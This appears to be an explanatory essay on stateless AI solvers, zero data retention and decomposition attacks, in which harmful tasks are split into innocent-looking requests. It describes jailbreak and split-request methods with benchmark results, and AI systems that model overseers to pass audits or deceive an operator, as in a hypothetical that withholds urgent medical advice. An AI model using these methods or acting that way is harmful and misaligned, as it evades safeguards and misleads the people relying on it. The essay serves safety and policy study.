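# Keeping no record of users and catching harm split across many requests

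## Background: a translator, a solver that does not know its users, and harm split over many requests

Some proposals for safer AI divide a system into two models, a translator and a more powerful solver. The translator takes a user's request in ordinary language, writes it as a formal problem, and later turns the solver's answer back into prose. The solver receives only formal problems in a restricted domain, such as scheduling or theorem proving, and its designers try to make sure that it learns nothing about the users.

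A system like that has little use for a memory of its users, so proponents tend to favour handling requests one at a time, with little or no logging. But some harmful projects can be split into requests that each look innocent, and someone can spot the project only by comparing them, which requires a record. People disagree about who should keep that record, and some think nobody should.

The translator and solver pair is a proposed design. Most of the evidence about user records and harm split across requests comes from commercial language-model services, where a single model reads what people write and does the work. These services have already faced the same conflict between keeping no records and catching split-up harm.

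### What crosses between the two models

Engineers already use a version of this split, though they built it for accuracy, not safety. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) study language models that work as "formalizers". A person describes a problem in words, and the model writes a specification in a formal language (SMT-LIB2 for logic, MiniZinc for problems with constraints, PDDL for planning). A conventional solver runs the specification and returns a result, which may be a proof outcome, a set of values or an error message. For example, if a florist wants a delivery route for Valentine's Day, the language model, as translator, gives the solver only a table of distances and an instruction to minimise the total. The solver returns an order for the stops without receiving any information about the florist, the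 flowers or the date.

The solver's output also needs to be translated back into plain language. *ABDA-NL* (2026) pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that works out which conclusions follow from a set of arguments. The model explains the engine's result in fluent prose and relates it to the facts of the case. It also drafts formal statements from plain English, and the user sees the exact formal version before it takes effect.

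A translation can run without errors and still be wrong. The specification may leave out a constraint or have the wrong goal, and the solver will still solve it because it has no copy of the original request to compare it with. Having a language model review the specifications was a poor remedy. Vaccarino and colleagues found that such reviews spoiled 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, compared with 1.3% when fixed, rule-based checks guided the repairs. The missing request also matters for misuse, because if the translation leaves out what the answer is for, nothing on the solver's side can recover it.

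In the engineering version, the solver is a conventional program with no model of people. The proposals concern a solver that is a powerful learned model, so its designers have to keep it from learning about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) asked for more work on systems that do without models of humans, partly because a system that understands people well is better placed to manipulate them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and to use tools that inspect its internals to check that it is not thinking about anything else. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a related idea, an AI whose designers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. A commenter on that page doubts that anyone would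 accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers withholding facts about people and the training process from a model, so that it cannot easily predict what a human would say and has more reason to answer honestly.

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted useful tasks turned into human-independent ones either by people alone or by systems that do not model people. The translator departs from this condition because it models the members of the public it chats with. The two-part design allows this in the weaker system, the translator, so that the stronger one, the solver, can avoid modeling people.

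Solver ignorance is the aim of keeping the solver from learning about its users, its overseers or its own past use. It comes in degrees. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. A problem about public transport will almost always mention passengers, and a column of readings that dips every night suggests that whoever produced it sleeps.

### Stateless, episode, retention, linking

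An episode is one self-contained run of the solver, from receiving a problem to returning an answer. A system is stateless if it carries nothing over from one request to the next, so a stateless solver starts each episode with no information from earlier ones.

Retention means storing requests and answers for some period after processing them, which a company can do even if its model remembers nothing between conversations. OpenAI's documentation for developers distinguishes "application state", which some features need to finish a task, from abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses and which the company keeps for up to 30 days by default. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's contractual promise not to retain requests and answers. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep an eligible customer's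 prompts or the model's responses after processing the request.

Linking means establishing that separate requests come from one person or serve one task, which are not always the same. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "linkable group", a set of requests that look to the service as though they come from one user, from an "access coalition", a set of requests whose answers end up in the same hands. One person with four accounts is a single coalition spread over several groups, while an office sharing one login may be a single group containing several coalitions. Linking over time also requires something to compare new requests with, so a service that retains nothing cannot do it, though what it retains may be much less than the full text.

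A decomposition attack divides a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable alone and combines the answers elsewhere. Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an early account, in which a weak model and a well-guarded strong one together managed harmful tasks more often than either did separately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, put numbers on it with fifty hard biosecurity questions that guarded models tend to refuse. Asked outright, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave up the right answer about 1% of the time. When the researchers split the questions up, the figure rose to about 50%. (The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses account for part of that.)

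### Two reasons for keeping no record

People who want no logs may want them for either of two reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Solver ignorance is a safety aim that limits what information reaches the solver. The translator must not pass personal details to the solver, and the people who train the solver must not train it on the history of its own use. User privacy is the aim that no operator, provider or outsider can read or trace a person's requests. This covers the company running the machines, its staff, and anyone who might break in or intercept network traffic. It does not limit what the model may learn while answering.

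Apple introduced *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024 to run AI requests from its devices privately. The user's device encrypts each request so that only machines with verified software can open it. Those machines delete the data once they have returned the answer, and Apple's own staff cannot read it even during processing. Apple calls this "stateless computation", and according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirement stayed the same when the company extended the system to Google's data centres. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without tying it to a person. The model still reads the whole request, including any personal information in it. Apple says it must, since a large model cannot work on text it cannot decrypt. If that model were a solver of the kind safety researchers worry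 about, it would therefore receive detailed information about people, even though the system keeps that information private from everyone else.

The reverse is just as easy to build. A company could use a translator that strips every request down to bare mathematics and still file each conversation under the customer's name and card number. The solver would receive no information about any customer, but an employee with the right password could read every conversation.

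A log therefore harms privacy and solver ignorance in different ways. It harms privacy as soon as someone can read it or trace a person through it. It harms solver ignorance only if its contents get back to the solver, through training data or the text of a later problem. Solver ignorance is thus a reason to keep the log away from the solver, and concluding that no log should exist requires a further argument.

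### A burglar with three formal problems

Consider a would-be burglar who wants three things worked out.

- **Gaps:** given a long series of readings, find the stretches of the day when the values regularly drop.
- **Route:** given a set of points and the distances between them, find the shortest path that visits them all.
- **Schedule:** given a list of forbidden intervals, fit a set of jobs around them.

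Together, the answers form a plan for burgling homes while the owners are out. The translator could easily have refused if the burglar had described that plan. But each of the burglar's requests has the same content and wording as a legitimate one. Utilities look for gaps in time series every day, couriers want short routes, and anyone who plans staff rotas has to schedule around the hours when people are unavailable.

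The table below shows how the three requests pass through the system. In this example, the burglar uses one account and encrypted connections, both models are stateless, and one provider runs them both and keeps an ordinary log.

| After the request about | Translator has | Solver has | Provider has | Outside observer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | The wording and the readings | A series of numbers and a definition of a gap | One log entry under one account | The time and rough size of one exchange with the service |
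| Route | The wording and the list of places, with nothing left of the gaps | A table of distances | Two entries under the same account | The same for two exchanges |
| Schedule | The wording and the hours to avoid, with nothing left of the other two | A list of intervals and jobs | Three entries under the same account | The same for three exchanges |

Besides the burglar, only the provider has all three pieces, and only because it keeps a log. Under zero data retention, it keeps only what it needs for billing. If the provider keeps the log but the burglar opens three accounts, it still has the three entries, but they are mixed in with thousands of similar ones and nothing obvious links them.

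Even the full log is weak evidence of an attack, because a utility that sends repair crews to its customers could have legitimate reasons to ask all three questions in one week. Sun and colleagues observe that linking requests can miss an attack if it is split over several histories, and can make unrelated people's requests look like an attack if they are merged.

The burglar example shows the structure of the problem but understates the stakes, because anyone can get a short route from a free app. Brown and colleagues measure what they call misuse uplift, which is the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the strong model's help minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes by itself. For the burglar, that difference is close to zero. The cases that worry researchers have the same structure, but they include pieces that the attacker could not have solved without the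 strong model.

### Why a better judge of single requests does not help

A cleverer filter cannot solve the provider's problem with the burglar's requests, because a courier could send the same route problem. Any filter that judges the request alone must treat the two alike, so at that step it blocks the same share of couriers as of burglars.

Suppose the judge blocks each of the three kinds of request with probability *p*, independently, and the burglar gets one try at each. The burglar then gets all three answers with probability (1 − *p*)³. To stop half of all burglars, *p* has to be about 0.21, which means turning away roughly a fifth of the utilities, couriers and planners who ask for the same things. If the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that the judge wrongly blocks) is held to 1%, the burglar succeeds 97% of the time.

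Real requests are seldom word-for-word identical, and their phrasing may keep some trace of purpose. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts for harmful content, could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of questions that models answer freely. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. The same training took it to 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, which try to talk a model into answering a forbidden request. The pieces therefore carried some signal, but they were still plain-English questions about biology and computer security. A filter on the solver's side would have only a table of distances. The more the translator withholds from the solver, the less that filter has to work with, and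 a filter on the translator's side would have only the words the burglar chose to type.

Sun and colleagues built this difficulty into their tests. They broke 91 harmful tasks into 365 pieces of functionality, then gathered 11,393 harmless requests for those pieces. They call these requests "matched controls", and they correspond to the utilities, couriers and planners in the burglar example. They conclude that better classification of a single request cannot resolve the ambiguity, because the piece it asks for is ordinary. The harm comes from combining the pieces, which happens where the service cannot see it. Any defence therefore has to use information from outside the request, and the obvious candidate is other requests. A detector that judges a request together with earlier ones is called a stateful monitor.

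### Who could hold the record

Commercial services have faced the same problem. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems compatible with zero data retention judged each interaction alone. It was previewing a system meant to detect such risks without retaining customers' data. Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), had instead required 30 days of data retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Both cases bear directly on linking requests and on user privacy, but only indirectly on solver ignorance, because neither company was trying to keep a solver from knowing its users.

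The choice is who, if anyone, holds the record. If nobody does, the system accepts that some split-up tasks will get through. The provider could hold it, since it already runs the machines and can compare requests across all its customers. The translator could hold it alone, out of the solver's reach. The customer could store it on their own systems, where the provider's software would scan it. Or the record could sit inside a mechanism that nobody can easily open or trace to a person. One such mechanism is an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents its operator is not supposed to be able to read. Another is a scheme of anonymous credentials, which are cryptographic tokens that prove a right, such as a remaining quota, without revealing who holds it.

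## The case for keeping no record of requests

Someone might want to keep no record of requests because of solver ignorance or user privacy. These arguments fail at different points, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Why an ignorant solver is easier to check

The main argument of *Thoughts on Human Models* is that whether people can trust a system's work after inspecting it depends on what the system knew. Suppose engineers ask a very capable system to design the public transport of a new city. They try it on made-up cities first, and the designs look sensible and come with persuasive figures. If the system knew only about transport, the designs most likely look good because they are good. If it also knew what impresses transport engineers, it could have made the designs look good without making them good, and the engineers can't tell from the designs whether it did.

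Kumar and Garrabrant say that the engineers have lost an independent audit. Invented numbers show how much that can matter. If one candidate plan in ten is good, and inspectors pass every good plan and 5% of the bad ones, a plan that passes has a 69% chance of being good. If the system knows its inspectors well enough to get half of its bad plans past them, that chance falls to 18%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

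Engineers who keep adjusting a system until its designs stop looking odd are selecting for designs that get past them, even if the system knows nothing about them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only when someone debugs the system, while a system that models its judges can tailor its designs to them on every run. They compare such a system to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

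Their other argument is that bugs will probably make the first very powerful system differ somewhat from the one its designers had in mind, so the designers should want the near misses to be harmless too. A sign error in the objective of a puzzle-solving system makes it fail at puzzles, but the same error in an objective about human happiness might make a system pursue misery. OpenAI had a small accident of this type while training its early language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would have turned the output into gibberish, but the change also flipped a second sign, which prevented this. The raters had instructions to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

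Manipulation becomes easier too, since a system that understands its overseers can predict which mistakes they will make and what they will fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system which accurately encodes human values gives outsiders something to threaten. They also raise two more speculative worries: that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts. (They think the second risk rises only a little.)

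Garrabrant later settled on a different main reason. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said that twenty years of hard work might teach researchers to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. If that is right, overseers can enforce a ban on all modelling of people, but not a ban on only the manipulative kind.

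### What a history of requests would give back

So far this argument is only about what the solver knows. It connects to logs through what Kumar and Garrabrant call "implicit human models", the hints that even a puzzle contains about whoever set it. A collection of formal problems can reveal a lot about the people who set them, even if each problem reveals very little.

Suppose a typical problem reveals a tenth of a bit of information about the people behind it, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A stateless solver never has more than that tenth of a bit, beyond what it learned in training. A solver that has stored ten thousand past problems has a thousand bits, if the information simply adds up. The real total would be lower because many details would repeat each other, though some reveal something only in combination.

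The most damaging part of such a history would be the follow-ups. The translator tends to send a slightly altered version of a problem soon after a user rejects an answer, and moves on when the user is satisfied. A solver with access to the sequence could learn which answers people accept. It might also infer that problems that never lead to anything are tests. Stripping every name and place from the problems wouldn't prevent this, because the information lies in their order and repetition.

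This is a good reason for a stateless solver. Supporters of keeping nothing also argue that, as a precaution, nobody else should keep a log either. A log of real problems with real reactions is excellent training material, so a company that has one will be under constant pressure to train on it. A safety case that relies on every future engineer declining to do so is weaker than one in which the log does not exist. That is fair, but the argument depends on how well companies keep logs separate from training data, and a company that could demonstrate that separation would have answered it.

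### An agent that lives for one episode but remembers the rest

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that is the most fully developed design related to the stateless solver. The agent is meant to solve a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. A capable enough system could earn the most by seizing control of the reward and of anyone who might interfere.

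The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and any remaining steps score zero. The agent chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when that reward is already final, so gaining power there would not increase its reward.

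The agent might still come to believe that its reward is whatever number sits in the computer's memory, and plan to have someone change the number later. Cohen and colleagues therefore make it favour theories of the world that need little memory while an episode is running. A theory that needs ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. They assume that an accurate theory in which the agent's actions affect the outside world, and the outside world then affects the current reward, takes more memory than one that leaves this out. Given that assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless theories for good approaches one as β approaches zero. The result concerns the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computation for anyone to run it.

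The agent in this design remembers everything from earlier episodes. At the start of each new episode, it adopts the theory that best fits all that has happened so far, including every word the operators typed and every reward they gave. It therefore keeps getting better at predicting operators, which brings back the audit problem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has a reason to give convincing solutions, but has a reason to give correct ones only to the extent that the operator can recognise them.

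The researcher Wei Dai responded to an earlier version of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) with an example. An operator describes their symptoms and asks the agent whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, the agent earns more reward by saying no, because an operator who hears "yes" will leave the room and the rewards will stop. Paul Christiano objected that people given answers that merely look good would be far behind anyone with a less restricted AI adviser.

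Cohen replied to Dai that the room needs no operator if a program can check the answers. Theorem proving is one such domain, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive it is. A solver in such a domain could have goals that end with the episode, no memory of earlier episodes, and no human judge to please.

Keeping no record of requests limits what a solver can learn about people over time, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't change the solver's goals. A solver that forgets everything might still have a goal that extends beyond the episode, and its answer gives it a way to pursue that goal.

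### Shah's case for watching the thinking

Shah agrees with Garrabrant that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but disagrees about the remedy. Shah thinks the amount a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the feedback that trains it. A physics system trained by people doesn't need to learn much about them.

Garrabrant argued for one exception in their conversation, and Shah accepted it. Feedback on how a system reasons, rather than only on its results, reveals a lot about the people who give it. Shah guessed that for a physics system it might multiply the information about humans by ten, but said the number was made up. It would make little difference for a marketing system, because the task already involves so much information about people.

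Shah still wants that feedback, because a system trained only on results may reach them by a process that nobody understands or would approve of. The system's ignorance of people also may not last. A system that is far more capable than people and has its own goals has reason to want resources, and therefore to study the world they come from, including us. It could learn about people quickly, and nobody would have trained it to care what they want. Shah thought the ignorant design was safer for a system somewhat smarter than humans, but more frightening as systems get much smarter than that.

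Garrabrant conceded being unsure which approach carried more risk and not wanting to rely on ignorant systems forever. Garrabrant mostly argued that the two kinds of risk are different enough for researchers to study both. Shah was more critical, and thought a plan in which people oversee a system's reasoning was more than a hundred times more likely to work.

Part of the reason is usefulness. People want very few of the things a capable system might do, and any information that narrows the choice is also information about people. A system that gets little of it will be limited in what it can do for anyone. The translator is meant to get around this by reducing a person's wishes to a specification, but a solver that has no information about passengers will not point out that the timetable leaves them no time to change trains.

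What does Shah's argument mean for record-keeping? Someone who wants to oversee a solver's thinking needs something to look at, and a rule against keeping anything would take it away. But the solver's working on a formal problem is mostly a record of the solver. Overseers could keep it without any note of who asked, and without ever showing it to the solver again. So the supporters of solver ignorance have no need to oppose all records. They have strong reason to oppose any memory inside the solver, even a small one. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should model people very well or not at all, and a solver that picks up a partial picture of its users from old problems would be a poor compromise. (They also say that they do not mean their arguments to be decisive.)

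### What zero data retention promises, and what it leaves out

The privacy argument would hold even if the solver were perfectly safe, because it concerns the translator's side of the system, where people type in their own words.

The strongest case for keeping no record of requests starts from the same fact as the case for monitoring, which is that requests can reveal more together than they do separately. Three innocent requests can add up to a plan for a burglary, which is why a provider would want to compare them. But if someone asks about the side effects of a drug, then about sick pay, then about how to explain a hospital stay to a six-year-old, an employer or an insurer could learn a great deal from the three requests together, even though each reveals little. One team at a privacy workshop that OpenAI (2026) held in Dublin made a similar observation about online posts, that what others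 can infer from the pattern may be more sensitive than anything in the text. A system that can link requests well enough to find the burglar can also find the patient. A provider can promise not to look, but a thief could still steal the text or a court could order the provider to hand it over. Either would get less if the provider had already deleted it.

Commercial providers sell this protection as zero data retention. A comparison of OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's *API and data retention* shows that "zero" needs some qualification.

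| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Business customers that the company approves | Business customers that arrange it with the sales team |
| Content the company may keep anyway | Images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material | Conversations that its safety systems flag, for up to two years, and whatever the law requires |
| Models outside the promise | Any model the company withdraws from a particular customer, with written notice | Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on, unless the company authorises an exception |
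| Examples of features outside it | Stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs | Uploaded files, batch jobs, running code on Anthropic's machines |

Some of these exceptions follow from what the features do, since a company cannot run a batch job overnight without storing it. OpenAI's reserved power to withdraw models matters more. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can move a customer onto terms under which it keeps content flagged by its classifiers, which its staff may read. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results, even for customers whose text it deletes.

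Zero data retention with an exception for flagged content is a reasonable way to catch someone who openly asks for something terrible, but it is close to useless when the task is split across several requests. A provider that keeps only suspicious requests will delete all three of the burglar's, because each looks harmless by itself. Keeping the classifier verdicts doesn't help either, since three verdicts of "harmless" don't show that the requests are harmful together.

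### Who asks for it

Organisations that hold other people's secrets have the most obvious reason to want zero retention. OpenAI describes customers with financial records, health data and confidential business plans, and writes that a provider's demand to keep sensitive content often conflicts with these customers' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI is selling the alternative, but the conflict is easy to see. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality and must answer for every copy of a client's file, including any on someone else's computer. A bank is in much the same position with its customers' accounts.

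A hospital may prefer that the provider keep no records, but US health law does not seem to require this. Anthropic offers customers who handle patient records under HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, a separate arrangement built on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them they do not need zero retention as well. The arrangement it recommends deliberately keeps some records.

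The demand became very visible in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its 30-day retention rule. Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the rule, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Verge. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an unnamed adviser to businesses who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026) cited a report by The Information that some firms were limiting which models their staff could use, and for which tasks.

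Much of this evidence is second-hand or anonymous, and some of the most vocal critics had a commercial interest. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which would both like to be the trusted alternative, warned companies in July that AI developers could absorb their know-how. The companies mostly feared that a provider would train on their trade secrets or compete with them, which is a narrower complaint than privacy in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on business customers' data by default. Tom's Hardware notes that both collect metadata about how customers use their services, and that customers find it hard to learn what is in it. The providers' own behaviour is better evidence that the demand is real. OpenAI publicly recommitted to zero retention in August, and Anthropic softened its rule for some business customers.

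A retention rule may also leave a provider less able to detect misuse than before if it drives enough customers away. Forlini reports that companies are reacting by looking at open models, which they can download and run on machines they control. Requests handled this way never reach a provider, so no provider can link them.

But the firms that leave over a retention rule are mostly banks and software companies, which were never the danger. An attacker who leaves needs the skill to run another model, which is usually less capable. That is a real obstacle to the attacks that worry researchers most, which depend on help only a frontier model can give. The practical argument explains why providers gave way better than it justifies their decision.

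### What data-protection law asks for

The legal version of the argument is the principle of data minimisation. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. The same article's storage limitation rule lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

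Neither rule forbids a safety log. A provider can name detecting misuse as its purpose, but it then has to show that it needs the data for that purpose, that less data would not be enough, and that it deletes the data once it no longer needs it. Keeping everything in case it proves useful fails that test, and so does keeping full conversations if short summaries would be enough. The report on OpenAI's Dublin workshop describes minimisation in practice as covering both how much data an organisation collects and how far it can transform what it keeps, so that the data stays useful with less risk to the people in it. Providers therefore have many options between keeping full transcripts and keeping nothing.

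The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the records are "necessary". A provider has a respectable case for keeping what it needs to link requests if linking does catch people who split up harmful tasks. But if anyone can evade it by opening a few more accounts, the provider is storing the private questions of millions of honest users for very little benefit, and the principle counts heavily against it.

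The law bears much less on what the solver receives. A table of distances with no account attached may not be personal data, although it could become so if the points are people's homes and someone can work out whose. Data-protection law is about identifiable people, so it would not stop a solver from learning a great deal about human beings in general from records that identify nobody.

### What gets through, and what would have to stop it

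Supporters of keeping no record have to accept that some harmful tasks split across many requests, like the burglar's, will succeed. They can reply that there are other protections that don't require any memory of users.

The provider can refuse whole subjects. Reuters notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 with guardrails that bar its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. Such a rule works as well on the first request as on the hundredth. But it turns away people who defend computer systems along with those who attack them. It also fails when a piece of the task no longer looks like part of the forbidden subject, which a good translation into formal mathematics would tend to cause.

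Responsibility can also move to the customer. OpenAI makes businesses with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. A bank that offers an assistant to its staff knows who they are and can keep whatever logs it likes, so in practice "no record" often means that only the provider keeps no record. This arrangement fails if the customer does not check what its users do, or is itself the attacker.

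The remaining protections have nothing to do with AI. A burglar still has to get past locks, neighbours and alarms, and a person who wants to make a dangerous substance has to obtain materials from suppliers who may ask questions. This is a good answer for burglary, where planning was always the easy part. It is much weaker for an attack on computer systems, where the last step may be running a program at home, or for any harm so large that even one success would be unacceptable.

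## The case for a provider that keeps and links requests

The evidence for comparing requests is strongest for attacks on computer systems. Most of it comes from Anthropic, whose threat intelligence team investigates misuse of the company's Claude models and publishes some of its cases.

### What investigators saw when they put requests together

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Their software divided the work into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and carried the results over from one session to the next. The attackers therefore had a full record of the project, while each request to the model contained only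 a fragment of it.

Anthropic also had records, and over the next ten days its investigators worked out how far the campaign reached, banned accounts as they identified them and notified affected organisations. They estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. No single request could have shown how many targets there were or which accounts belonged together.

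It is less clear that linking requests led Anthropic to detect the attack. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic recognised it by joining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic writes only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. In a shorter account, Anthropic says the campaign sent thousands of requests at its peak, often several a second. Counting requests could have revealed that activity without storing their text. The case is therefore good evidence that a record helps investigators who already suspect misuse, but weaker evidence that it would make them suspect it.

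Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole personal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. According to the full account, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this all happened within about a month. Viewed together, the sessions showed one operator doing work that would once have taken a team. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the operation. It banned the accounts and began building a classifier (an automated screening tool) for that kind of activity.

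In another case from August, North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. Public reporting first led Anthropic to a large number of accounts, and information from partners led it to more. The company then improved its tools for storing and comparing the known signs of the scheme. Outside leads like these are a strong practical argument for keeping some records, because a provider that has deleted everything has nothing to check them against.

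Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in China that targeted about fifty organisations. Investigators found that the group's break-in attempts, search for flaws in security products and collection of foreign military documents were parallel projects of one team with shared tools. They also learned that two of the operators were undergraduates and one was interviewing for a job at a security company. The case also shows how much a provider can learn about anyone whose requests it keeps.

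Two other cases in the same report look more like the burglar's. In one, a user was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that each request (a price quote, a tender document, a search for a supplier) seemed mundane, but the user had also written briefings that described the purchases as a way to get around European trade controls. Those briefings made the purpose of the other requests clear. A user who never stated that purpose would be much harder to spot.

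In the other case, a company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. The company's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people.

Zero data retention hindered one Anthropic investigation. Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' requests. Much of what Anthropic learned seems to have come from the platform's developers, who also worked through accounts outside that service. Anthropic concludes that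 safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention and checks on who the user is. But the filter that opened the case had judged a single request, and the operator was back within days of the bans.

These are all Anthropic's own accounts of operations it caught, so they can't show how many it missed. By September 2026 the company also had a retention rule to defend. Only one case in that month's report involved the models the rule covers, and it was about copying a model's abilities without permission.

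### Thirty days of records for the strongest models

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. The company keeps every prompt sent to these models, and every output, for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The first models in the class were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

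Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule was aimed at organisations with zero data retention. They could keep that arrangement for older models, but not in any workspace (a separately managed part of a customer's account) with access to the new ones. When customers used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the records stayed there.

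Anthropic gives two kinds of reason for keeping and linking requests. The first is that it helps a provider stop repeated attempts, such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each variation, independently of the others, someone who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider closes the account after ten blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 10%.

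This large benefit requires only a very small record, because the provider can count blocked requests and delete their text. Repeated attempts are therefore a good reason to keep some record of each account, but they do little to justify storing conversations.

The second reason, and a much better argument for keeping text, is that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers can look across many requests. No filter marks a piece of a split-up task as worth saving when it arrives. Its meaning may become clear only two weeks later, when another request or an outside tip gives investigators a reason to go back to it. To make that possible, a provider has to keep the text of every request for a while.

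Anthropic limits who may read the records, but its description of those limits changed over the summer. The table compares the original wording with Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* as of October 2026.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or when the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
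| Who may read it | A small group of approved reviewers, using tools that prevent copying, export and downloading | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Record of each access | A tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress | The same |
| What stays after 30 days | Data that is part of a safety investigation, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Data that automated safety systems have flagged, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

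The newer wording commits Anthropic to less. The phrase "for example" allows other grounds for access, and an automated flag is now enough to keep data past the deadline, whereas the original wording required an investigation. Anthropic's practice may not have changed. Eligible customers who want their own check can hold the encryption keys and receive logs of who looked at their data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to work with. By October, some could use Fable with zero retention again. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the replacement, which keeps the records in the customer's own storage, entered public beta in November.

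Keeping records for 30 days is a compromise. Ten days of investigation fits easily within that period, and a month-long extortion spree barely fits. But two pieces of a task that arrive more than 30 days apart are never in the record together. A longer record would catch slower projects, but it would also expose more of everyone else's conversations to theft or a court order.

The rule weakens user privacy by design, but it need not affect solver ignorance as long as the records never reach the solver.

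### Reading one user's history

Investigators can reconstruct a campaign after it ends, but stopping one in progress requires an automatic detector. Brown and colleagues tested in a 2025 benchmark whether such a detector performs better when it can see a user's earlier requests.

The researchers first needed questions that could test safeguards. One leading misuse dataset was unsuitable because guarded models answered more than 99.9% of its questions. The researchers had a strong model rewrite those questions to be more harmful. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, guarded models refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions met these criteria, along with some on cybersecurity.

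The simplest detector with a memory reads a user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. It worked well when around half of a user's requests were harmful. It failed when the user mixed in many harmless requests, because the earlier harmful ones were then no longer among those it read.

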